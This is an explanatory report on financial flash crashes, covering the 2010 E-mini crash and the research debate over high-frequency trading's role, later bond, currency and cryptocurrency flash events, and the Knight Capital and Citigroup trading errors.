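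HFT firms were among the first buyers and built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it. In the final seconds before the pause they accounted for about half of all trading, yet their combined position grew by only 200 contracts, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. By then the remaining bids were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

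CME's system pauses trading automatically if the next trade would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points, so the system paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price held, and a few seconds later it began to climb.

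The fund sold 35,000 of its contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, at roughly 7,000 a minute compared with 2,600 a minute during the fall, yet the price rose. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to push the price down once other traders were willing to buy.

### Shares that sold for a cent

The futures price was already recovering when the most extreme trades in individual shares took place. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move so staff could check what was going on. The staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm holding shares it thought it had sold. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

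Some of these firms came back with wider spreads or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual securities. Firms that normally trade directly with small investors began sending those investors' orders to the exchanges, where few bids were left. Each firm was prudent to stop, since its program might otherwise have traded on false data, but so many stopped together that they removed the buyers everybody else was relying on.

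Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a share drops below a chosen price. Many came from individual investors. Some reached order books in which the only bids were stub quotes, placeholders that market makers post far from the market price to meet a formal duty to quote. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Some buy orders likewise found only stub quotes to sell, and some shares traded at $100,000.

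Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded were within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges agreed to cancel them all. Trades less than 60% away stood, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price bore the loss.

### How the 16 fast accounts traded

Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading in the E-mini on 6 May with the three days before. Their data covered over 15,000 accounts. For each trade they could see the buyer, the seller, the price, the time to the nearest second, and which side had traded against an order already in the book. They could not see orders that never traded, or how fast an account reacted, so they had to identify high-frequency traders by other means.

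The economists first looked for accounts that traded often but held small positions. An account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three earlier days. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from the final one by no more than 0.5% of that volume. About 200 accounts qualified. The economists classed the 16 with the most trades as high-frequency traders, because activity dropped sharply between the 16th and the 17th, and called the others market makers. A later study using message records confirmed that accounts chosen this way operate in milliseconds.

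The 16 accounts' share of trading fell from 34.22% on the earlier days to 28.57% on 6 May because total volume more than doubled, while their own trading rose from about 820,000 contracts a day to 1.46 million. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' combined position never exceeded 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, around six times what the two groups together were prepared to hold. This fits Huang and Wang's theory that market makers keep too little capacity for a rare, very large sale.

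The economists tested whether the HFT accounts had changed their behaviour by relating the accounts' purchases in each second to the price changes in that second and the previous 20. On the earlier days, the HFT accounts bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (a quarter of an index point) than when it stayed the same, while market makers sold about 14 more. So the HFT accounts tended to trade in the direction of the price, while market makers traded against it and helped to steady it.

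During the fall, only one of the estimated effects for the HFT group differed significantly from normal, but the market makers' tendency to buy in the same second as the price fell almost disappeared. After the pause, the HFT group sold instead of buying when the price rose, although a joint test of all the changes was not significant.

The data are too imprecise to show that the fast accounts' response to price changes was unchanged during the fall. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and the published estimates imply a wide margin of error. The response could have been about 40% weaker than usual, or almost 50% stronger, without the test detecting it.

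The economists also examined the last 100 contracts traded before each drop in the best bid. On the earlier days, the HFT group made 34% of all sales to waiting bids, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%. In both periods, the HFT accounts were unusually good at selling just before the price fell. Sniping would produce this pattern, but the economists couldn't tell from trades alone whether the accounts were reacting to other people's orders or to private information.

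### Exacerbated, contributed, unchanged

The same economists described the role of HFT differently in earlier versions of the paper. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but "exacerbated market volatility" by their responses to the selling. After buying for a few minutes, these traders began to compete with the fund for the remaining bids. They made money that day, while slower intermediaries lost significant amounts. Yet the economists also calculated in that version that HFT positions were so small compared with the selling that these firms "could have neither caused nor prevented" the fall without dramatically changing their strategies.

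When high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their 3,300 contracts, others had to absorb them at a critical moment, so "exacerbated" is a fair description of those minutes. But the records don't show that the price would have fallen less if these traders had been absent altogether. All 3,300 contracts would then have needed other buyers from the start. The traders still held about 1,300 after their sales, so over the whole fall they took a small amount of selling off the market.

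By 2014 the wording was that HFT "contributed" to the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues described how. Suppose only 100 contracts are left at the best bid of 1,000.00. Fast traders fill those bids, then immediately bid for 100 contracts at 999.75 and offer 100 at 1,000.00, where they are first in the queue. If the selling continues, they buy back at 999.75 and make $1,250 between them. If it stops, they can buy back at 999.75 only if somebody will still sell there, but their place in the queue lets them quickly resell, without a loss, anything they have bought.

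In a calm market this only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. But it costs slower market makers money, and the economists argued that these market makers respond by holding fewer contracts, so a large sale overwhelms them sooner. The trades are visible in the data, but their effect on market makers' willingness to hold contracts is not, and the economists could not estimate it because the CFTC had closed academic access to the records. The claim that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash therefore rests partly on theory.

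The 2017 version says only that the fast accounts' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. It describes their selling before price drops on 6 May as qualitatively similar to earlier days, whereas the 2014 version listed the same decline from 55% to 39% among "significant changes". The narrower wording is easier to support, but it doesn't clear HFT of blame, because the same selling does more harm in a thin order book, and by the end this one held bids for only about 1,000 contracts. *'Flash Crash'*, a summary for a general audience (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), still stressed that high-frequency traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers.

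Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the account data are confidential. The 2014 version acknowledged that other researchers would probably never be able to validate the results.

### The pause and the broken link between markets

Most of the contracts that long-term buyers didn't take went to a group that Kirilenko and colleagues called opportunistic traders. As prices fell, these accounts bought about 31,000 more contracts than they sold. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who bought the E-mini while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling to the stock market but also gave sellers of futures indirect access to the stock market's buyers.

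Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), argued that the crash deepened because arbitrage between the two markets failed. They had the fund's trading records as well as order-book data. They estimated that arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and that prices in the two markets did not line up again until about 2:53:30. This would help explain why the steepest fall came only after the fund had been selling for 12 minutes.

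The fund's records also show that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which contradicts a claim by Nanex, a market data firm, that the fund never sold directly to waiting bids. Some of the limit orders may have remained above the falling price, which could be why the algorithm sold more than 9% of the volume once the price recovered.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the order books in finer detail. Until the pause, orders for SPY on Nasdaq kept responding to price changes in Chicago within 7 to 8 milliseconds, so slow communication can't explain the breakdown. Aldrich and his colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs reached their position limits. An arbitrageur who keeps buying futures and selling shares can profit on every pair of trades and still build up a larger position on each exchange than the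 firm guaranteeing the trades will allow.

The CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the five-second pause. The timing makes this plausible, since a fall that had lasted 13 minutes ended almost at once. The pause may have stopped the fall, but it did not restore normal trading. For the next eight minutes, SPY and the E-mini no longer moved together. For about three of those minutes, SPY cost more than the E-mini, and the gap reached the equivalent of five index points or more.

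Aldrich and colleagues proposed that late trade reports may also have influenced the crash. Trades away from the exchanges made up about 18% of SPY's volume that day. From 2:42:45, some reports of these trades arrived late but looked current, so the public data feed jumped back and forth between current and outdated prices. The highest and lowest reported prices within a quarter of a second differed by more than 50 cents on 878 occasions on 6 May, and once at most on the other days they sampled. A market maker's program might reasonably have stopped quoting when the current price was unclear.

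The late reports got a warning label at 2:46:18, once the delay reached the 90 seconds then allowed. By then the E-mini had been rising for more than half a minute, so the labels can't have started its recovery. Aldrich and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and accepted that the delays might have been a symptom of heavy trading.

According to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), CME Group, whose exchange lists the E-mini, rejected the conclusion that the E-mini had caused the day's events and described the fund's sale as genuine hedging for a $75 billion portfolio.

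### Was there a warning in the order flow?

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that trouble had been building for hours. Since losses to better-informed traders can drive market makers away, they looked for signs that trading had become one-sided, using a measure called VPIN. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the differences:

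VPIN = average of |buy volume − sell volume| / total volume, over the most recent blocks.

VPIN is 0.2 if buyers start 60% of the trading in every block and sellers 40%, and 1 if sellers start all of it. Easley and colleagues found that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash and suggested that regulators and traders could use it as an early warning. If they are right, market makers already had good reason to leave the market before the fund's sale.

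Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the measure reached its record high only after the crash and that it predicted volatility poorly. Its apparent success came mostly from its mechanical link to trading volume. Part of the problem is that VPIN estimates buying and selling from price movements instead of observing who started each trade, so a large price move can make trading look one-sided even if it was not. Easley and colleagues defended the measure in a published reply.

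The objection is serious, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the event and indicates more than a busy market. But order flow was unbalanced whether or not VPIN can forecast a crash. The account records show heavy net selling during the crash, and the bids had been thinning out since the morning.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing the E-mini. He had allegedly placed large sell orders a few ticks above the best offer and moved them as the price changed so that they would not trade. The authorities' expert, Terrence Hendershott, presented evidence that a large surplus of such orders affects later prices.

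Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020, after he had cooperated with prosecutors, a US judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. Because there was no trial, the authorities never had to prove in court that he had helped cause the crash.

Before Sarao pleaded guilty, Aldrich and colleagues had tested the claim that his orders contributed to the crash. They confirmed that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the half hour before it. The imbalance was deep in the order book, where Sarao was said to place his orders, while orders at the four prices nearest the market looked fairly balanced. But similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May were not followed by a crash.

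They then estimated the effect of adding 2,400 contracts to the sell side at the fourth to seventh price levels, the typical size and position of Sarao's alleged orders. Across 34 days, this lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points. The price had fallen by about 500 basis points before the pause, some 37,000 times as much. A second method, which followed the effect for two minutes, also gave tiny estimates. The five-second effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, possibly because he was active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

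This makes it unlikely that his orders moved the price much directly. However, an average over 34 days mostly describes markets with plenty of bids, and the same orders might have more effect when traders are nervous and the order book is thin. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out a chain of events in which some programs noticed the imbalance and withdrew, but they argued that even then neither Sarao nor anybody else could have foreseen the result.

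### What one crash can show about cause

The fund's sale is the best supported of these explanations. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, almost exactly the amount by which long-term selling exceeded long-term buying. It had earlier spread a sale of similar size over more than five hours, which suggests that the pace of the 6 May sale probably mattered more than its size. But the market was calmer during the earlier sale, and on 6 May other investors might have sold less if the price had not already been falling. These figures can't show how those investors would have behaved without the fund's sale.

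Aldrich and colleagues also compare 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any previous day and investors were under similar stress. The E-mini followed a similar path in the same hour of the afternoon but did not crash. Heavy message traffic and investor stress are therefore not enough to produce a crash. The comparison can't show what else was needed, though, because the fund's sale was not the only difference between the two days.

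They also built a simulation in which fast programs sell whenever the price has dropped by two ticks. When these programs and ordinary traders were equally likely to act, prices moved by at least 5% within a minute in 53% of runs. That rose to 68% when the researchers added selling pressure modelled on the fund's. The simulation shows the official explanation is possible. But the researchers wrote the destabilising behaviour into the programs, so we can't learn from it whether real HFT firms behaved that way.

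The trading records show that HFT firms never had large holdings, so they did not start the fall by dumping them. As the price fell, they sold contracts and traded with the price instead of steadying the market as a textbook market maker would. The records can't show whether a slower market would have handled the same sale better, because the fast accounts were active on all four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

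## Other sudden price moves, from single events to large samples

A single crash can't show whether HFT firms usually sell into a falling market or did so only during the crash of May 2010. Similar moves have since hit government bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and economists have collected samples of hundreds or thousands of smaller ones. Their conclusions about HFT differ, mostly because they count different events and traders.

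### Bonds, sterling and the yen

Official bodies investigated three of these moves. Staff of the US Treasury Department and four other agencies wrote *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) wrote *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), and the Reserve Bank of Australia published *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019).

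| | US Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 | Yen, 3 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10-year yield fell 16 basis points | Fell almost 9% against the dollar | Rose 3% against the dollar |
| Time taken | 6 minutes | About 40 seconds | About 30 seconds |
| Time of day | 9:33 a.m. in New York, usually busy | Just after midnight in London, usually quiet | Before Tokyo opened, on a Japanese holiday |
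| Recovery | 13 of the 16 basis points in 5 minutes | To 2.2% below the starting price in about 12 minutes | About half within a few minutes |

A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the Treasury event was a sudden jump in prices. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, at 8:30. Going by past reactions, they should have lowered the 10-year yield by about 2 basis points, but it fell by 11 within 25 minutes. Many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were closing those bets, which pushed bond prices up further. This doesn't explain the jump at 9:33, because no group of traders changed its net position much in the next 12 minutes. The staff also found no unusually large order, but the order book had only about a fifth of its usual depth for that time of day.

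The staff avoided the term HFT because they could not define it clearly, and instead studied principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer. These firms normally did more than half of the trading, and their share of trading in 10-year notes rose to 73.5% while prices climbed. Some of their algorithms kept offering bonds for sale, which probably helped to keep trading continuous, while others bought aggressively. When the staff examined individual algorithms, they found that most of the aggressive buying added to positions the algorithms already held, so it was not market makers replacing bonds they had just sold.

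Banks were no more dependable than principal trading firms. The firms offered smaller amounts but kept their spreads tight, whereas banks widened their spreads and at times offered no bonds for sale. The rise ended at about 9:39, when several large sell orders in 30-year futures became visible. Futures traders can see only the ten best prices on each side, and the rising price had brought these waiting orders within that range. Most of the orders never traded, so if they caused the reversal, they did so by changing other traders' expectations and programs' predictions.

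Sterling's fall has a clearer explanation. Banks that deal in currency options hedge by trading the currency itself, and that night their hedges required them to sell more sterling the further it fell. Some options also start or end when the exchange rate reaches a set level, which can force a large sale at once. Customers' stop-loss orders added to the selling. BIS estimated from the records of 12 banks that hedges and customer orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion. Total trading in the ten minutes around the fall was just over £2 billion on the two platforms it studied. The required sales levelled off near sterling's lowest price, which suggests that the fall stopped when the forced sellers had finished.

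Sterling's fall was orderly for the first eight seconds. It dropped from $1.26 to about $1.25, and £252 million changed hands on one currency platform with hardly any change in the spread. A news report about Brexit, which early commentators blamed for the fall, appeared two seconds later. Then CME paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds, and spreads on that platform widened sharply. Some market makers' programs use futures prices to set their own, so the pause may have made them withdraw, but the fall in sterling alone could have made them do so. Within another 20 seconds, several platforms had no bids left.

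BIS could not measure how much HFT firms had sold because its trading records were anonymous. It found that large banks, principal trading firms and firms serving small investors had all withdrawn for 2 to 30 minutes. Many of their programs could restart only after a manager intervened. As in May 2010, these checks protected each firm but kept potential buyers away.

Small investors in Japan probably played a large part in the yen's sudden rise. Many had borrowed yen to hold currencies that paid higher interest, and their brokers closed such positions automatically once losses reached a limit. The yen had been rising gently since Apple cut its revenue forecast earlier that hour. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, that gentle rise may have triggered more and more automatic orders, each of which bought yen. Some market-making programs switch themselves off in unusual conditions, and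 the gap between the buying and selling prices of a dollar briefly widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. Half a minute later the Australian dollar began to fall too. Traders told the Reserve Bank that this fall stopped when people at banks and investment institutions decided to buy. The programs may then have resumed quoting prices.

Stop-loss orders and option hedges trade regardless of the price, as the fund's algorithm did in May 2010, but neither is a form of HFT. The BIS also noted that when people still traded by telephone, prices sometimes jumped and dealers sometimes stopped quoting.

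### Forced sales in cryptocurrency markets

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges' own programs did much of the selling. Many traders use perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date, and exchanges let them hold positions far larger than their deposits. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys futures on $10,000 worth of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's program sells, or liquidates, the position before the price falls that far. The sale can lower the price enough that the program liquidates the next trader's position too.

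*Billions in liquidations*, by the asset manager CoinShares, links the crash to Donald Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell by more than 14% from that day's high, and exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions. That figure is the size of the positions, not traders' losses. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts and notes that people still disagree about the main cause.

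If a liquidation brings in too little to cover a trader's losses, the exchange pays the difference from an insurance fund. Once the fund runs out, the exchange can forcibly close solvent traders' positions at a price that keeps the exchange solvent, which is known as auto-deleveraging. Several large exchanges did this during the crash, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperliquid, liquidated $2.1 billion in 12 minutes, leaving a shortfall of $304.5 million. Auto-deleveraging then cost other traders $704.6 million, more than twice the shortfall.

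Hyperliquid publishes its auto-deleveraging rules, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out, so traders could have read them beforehand. But knowing the rules doesn't protect a trader from them. Someone who owns bitcoin and has bet on a fall as insurance can still lose that insurance during the fall it was meant to cover. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* therefore advises firms that hedge with these contracts to check an exchange's version of those rules first.

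The data are too limited to show how much of the fall the liquidations caused. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) explains that Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so outsiders have to infer the forced sales from their effects. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the feedback as subcritical, meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one other on average. Like the volume feedback in May 2010, it could enlarge the fall but not keep growing on its own. The same study compared seven cryptocurrency crashes and found that a common statistical warning sign, prices becoming slower to recover from small shocks, was absent before this one.

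The bitcoin crash was not a clear flash crash, because the tariff announcement was real news and only part of the lost value soon came back. The falls in some smaller coins were closer to flash crashes. CoinShares reports that the price of the coin ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance.

### Counting sudden price moves

Researchers must define such events before they can count them, and the definition also affects how they measure a single event. Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, defined a flash event as a move of at least five standard deviations followed by a period when trading was difficult or prices differed between platforms. He included the slower movement at the start of the yen's rise, so he timed it at six minutes, compared with about 30 seconds in the Reserve Bank of Australia's account.

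In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) used a much shorter timescale, searching US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. A fall counted if the price dropped at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8% in total, and rises had to meet the same thresholds. They found 18,520 events, which they attributed to crowds of competing programs because people could hardly have reacted to each other that quickly.

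But they had no records of who was trading, and a single large market order can produce the same pattern by using up the bids at ten successive prices within milliseconds. In that case the price falls quickly because the exchange processes orders quickly, and the seller could be a person. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, put much of the blame on US market rules, which allow certain orders to use up the bids on one exchange even while better bids, just behind the best price, are waiting on other exchanges.

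Another way to test the role of HFT is to look at the years before it was common. *Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities* (Gao and Mizrach, 2016) covers US shares from 1993 to 2011. Gao and Mizrach looked for extreme price moves during the day, like those that occur when an order book runs thin. Many of these moves soon reversed. On an average day about 0.6% of shares had such a breakdown, and the rate in 2010 and 2011 was below that average. Sudden crashes therefore don't require HFT, and its growth did not make them steadily more common. However, trading became cheaper and the rules changed over the same period, which could have hidden a harmful effect of HFT. Gao and Mizrach also found that HFT activity helped to predict breakdowns.

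### One falling share or many

Identifying the traders gives more direct evidence. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, used Nasdaq data that labelled trades by HFT firms. Their main method selected the largest 0.1% of each share's ten-second price changes. On average, HFT firms traded against these moves, which helped to steady prices. But when several shares moved sharply at once, the firms switched to trading in the same direction as the price. The researchers found no sign that HFT firms had caused the moves.

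Many of these moves probably did not resemble crashes. A US trading day contains 2,340 ten-second intervals, so the method selects about two per stock per day, however calm the market is. A market maker who buys during a ten-second dip might still withdraw from a fall that lasts ten minutes.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, looked for longer falls. They used order records for 37 large French shares traded in Paris in 2013. For every second they compared the recent trend in the price with its volatility:

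T = constant × (average trend over about 5 minutes) / (volatility over about 25 minutes).

In normal trading, T behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Values below about −4.9 counted as extreme falls. There were 148 extreme falls, or four per share over the year. The average fall was 1.35% in nine and a half minutes.

Trading in Technip shares on 25 June 2013 shows how the choice of method affects which price moves are detected. The shares lost 2.35% in 15 minutes through many small price changes. The day's largest ten-second drop was only 0.25%, and it came more than an hour earlier, when the price was fluctuating without a clear trend. The method of Brogaard and his colleagues selects the earlier period and misses the 15-minute fall, while the method used by Bellia and colleagues does the opposite.

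They mainly studied designated market makers, which receive lower fees for agreeing to quote prices regularly. In Paris, these were all specialist HFT firms or investment banks with HFT operations. During the 121 falls that affected one share or a few, the banks' market makers bought throughout and lost about €2,800 per fall on average. In the other 27 falls, which affected many shares at once, they sold in the final third of the fall, while slower traders bought.

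The market makers' contracts did little to discourage this selling. They had to quote on both sides 95% of the time, but for most of that time they could quote far from the market price. Bellia and colleagues estimate that supplying liquidity earned the banks about €25 in fee payments per fall, far less than they stood to lose. Selling was also reasonable given what they knew, because the sales that started these falls were, on average, based on good information. But their selling helped push prices below the level where they later settled.

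The 27 simultaneous falls are weak evidence by themselves because they took place on only two days, one of which brought news of French budget cuts. The finding is more believable because Brogaard and his colleagues saw a similar switch in another market, using a different definition. A market maker in many shares can absorb losses on one fairly easily, but when they all fall together, its losses add up and bad news is a more likely cause.

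Bellia and colleagues also examined periods of equally heavy selling that did not lead to an extreme fall. Designated market makers often sold in those periods too. The main difference was that slower traders bought much more. This supports the theory that a crash depends on whether enough buyers are present, and suggests that in Paris the slower buyers mattered most.

### Why an early version blamed HFT for the crashes

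An earlier version of the Paris study, a Frankfurt working paper, made a much stronger claim. In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) described HFT firms as "responsible for originating and exacerbating flash crashes". A later revision, *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during a flash crash?*, criticised designated market makers instead, and the published version, still based on the same 148 events, replaced "flash crashes" with "extreme price movements".

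The change of name was justified, because on average these falls were not flash crashes. In the 2020 version, prices about half an hour after the low point had recovered by only 0.33% for isolated falls and 0.78% for simultaneous ones, and were still 1.08% and 1.33% below their starting levels. About three quarters of an isolated fall was therefore permanent, as was nearly two thirds of a simultaneous one. Traders who start a lasting fall may only be bringing the price into line with what the company is worth.

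The 2020 version also used a broad definition of HFT. Investment banks with fast trading systems made 61% of the trades, counting their clients' orders, and specialist HFT firms made 21%. The early selling came mainly from the banks' trading on their own account and, in isolated falls, from their clients. Some of it may have been ordinary investment decisions that fast systems carried out. The Nasdaq labels usually cover only specialist firms, so the two studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether "HFT" was to blame without contradicting each other.

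The specialist firms' market makers held almost no net position during the falls, but the 2020 version found that changes in their quotes strongly predicted where prices went next, especially late in a simultaneous fall. These changes could have helped push prices down, because a market maker can lower the price without selling any shares, by cancelling its bid and posting a lower one. But the fastest firms would also be the first to change their quotes if they were only reacting to other people's sales, so this result doesn't prove that they drove prices down.

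### Damage that remains after a recovery

A trader who sold sterling at $1.15 did not recover the loss when the price rose above $1.20 half a minute later. Banks cancelled or repriced some trades by private agreement, but the currency market has no common rule for this. It also has no agreed way to determine the lowest price, which decides whether some option contracts pay out. Most of these losses were gains for someone else, and the BIS found no significant losses at any bank large enough to endanger the financial system.

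The measured effects on later trading are small. Liquidity in US Treasuries took about a week to recover in 2014, while spreads in sterling were close to normal by the first session after the weekend. Option prices implied higher volatility for a few days. In the following weeks, several platforms for small investors required larger deposits to trade sterling, which made trading more expensive but may have protected some customers.

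Liquidation can turn a temporary fall in price into a permanent loss for a trader. A bitcoin owner without debts can wait for the price to recover, but a trader whose position the exchange has closed no longer holds it when the price rises again. The same is true of the Japanese investors whose brokers closed their positions in 2019. Looking only at the price an hour later therefore understates the harm in markets where many people trade with borrowed money.

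Repeated crashes could also change behaviour in ways that don't show up in spreads. BIS worried that companies might stop hedging their currency risks if a fall lasting a few seconds could close out their hedges, though it had little evidence that this was happening. It also warned that firms might set their programs to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Many firms told BIS they were content to have left the market in 2016, even though they could have profited from buying at the lowest prices.

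## Failures inside one firm: Knight Capital and Citigroup

In the crashes described so far, most programs did what their owners had built them to do. Other incidents begin with a mistake inside one firm, such as a botched software update or a number typed into the wrong box. Regulators who investigate these mistakes can see the firm's internal limits, messages and software history, so they can explain how controls fail in a way they couldn't from trading data alone. Two of the best-documented cases are Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. In both, the unwanted orders came from programs that split other people's orders into smaller ones, not from high-frequency trading strategies.

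### Old code on one of Knight's servers

Knight Capital was a US broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

The code, called Power Peg, was part of Knight's order router, which received orders from the rest of the firm and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the router from sending more pieces once an order was complete. Knight left Power Peg on its servers after 2003. In 2005, when nobody was using Power Peg, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router. The move broke Power Peg, but Knight did not test whether it still worked.

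In July 2012 Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The router used this code for orders marked with a flag, and Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it would have been safe if the old code had been replaced on all eight servers, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

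When the scheme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, for example, the server bought them and, without the counter, kept sending buy orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the order was complete but did not pass this on to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better.

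### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

Knight could have found the problem before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". The same missing update had caused these errors in orders for pre-market trading. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

As soon as the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

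Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they undid the latest change, which is often a sensible response to a software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code had kept Power Peg switched off, so the seven servers began to make the same error as the eighth.

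Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires US brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The trading loss did far more damage. Knight's share price fell by about 75%, a group of Wall Street firms rescued it, and by July 2013 it had merged with a competitor. Firms therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent such errors, but this was not enough to make Knight install the missing checks.

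### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The *Final Notices* (2024) of two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, describe what happened next.

The order form had one box for the dollar value of a basket of shares and another for its quantity in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program created orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

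The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the program used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value.

Next, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which cancelled any order in the basket for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares and which no trader could override. The others were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. One soft block applied to the total value of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed no figure. The trader dismissed the soft blocks and then clicked "OK" in a final window that displayed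 a total of about $196 billion.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

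An execution algorithm began to sell at 8:56:40. It was set to spread the orders over the rest of the day. This slow pace and the suspensions kept the total sold to $1.4 billion. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Given the timing, the sales probably caused much of this brief fall, though the FCA says only that they "coincided" with it. The amount sold was about a third of what the fund sold in May 2010, but the market was probably thin because of the holiday.

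Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million. The German regulator, BaFin, also fined the bank's German unit almost €13 million, as it announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). According to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024), the unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained legally responsible for it.

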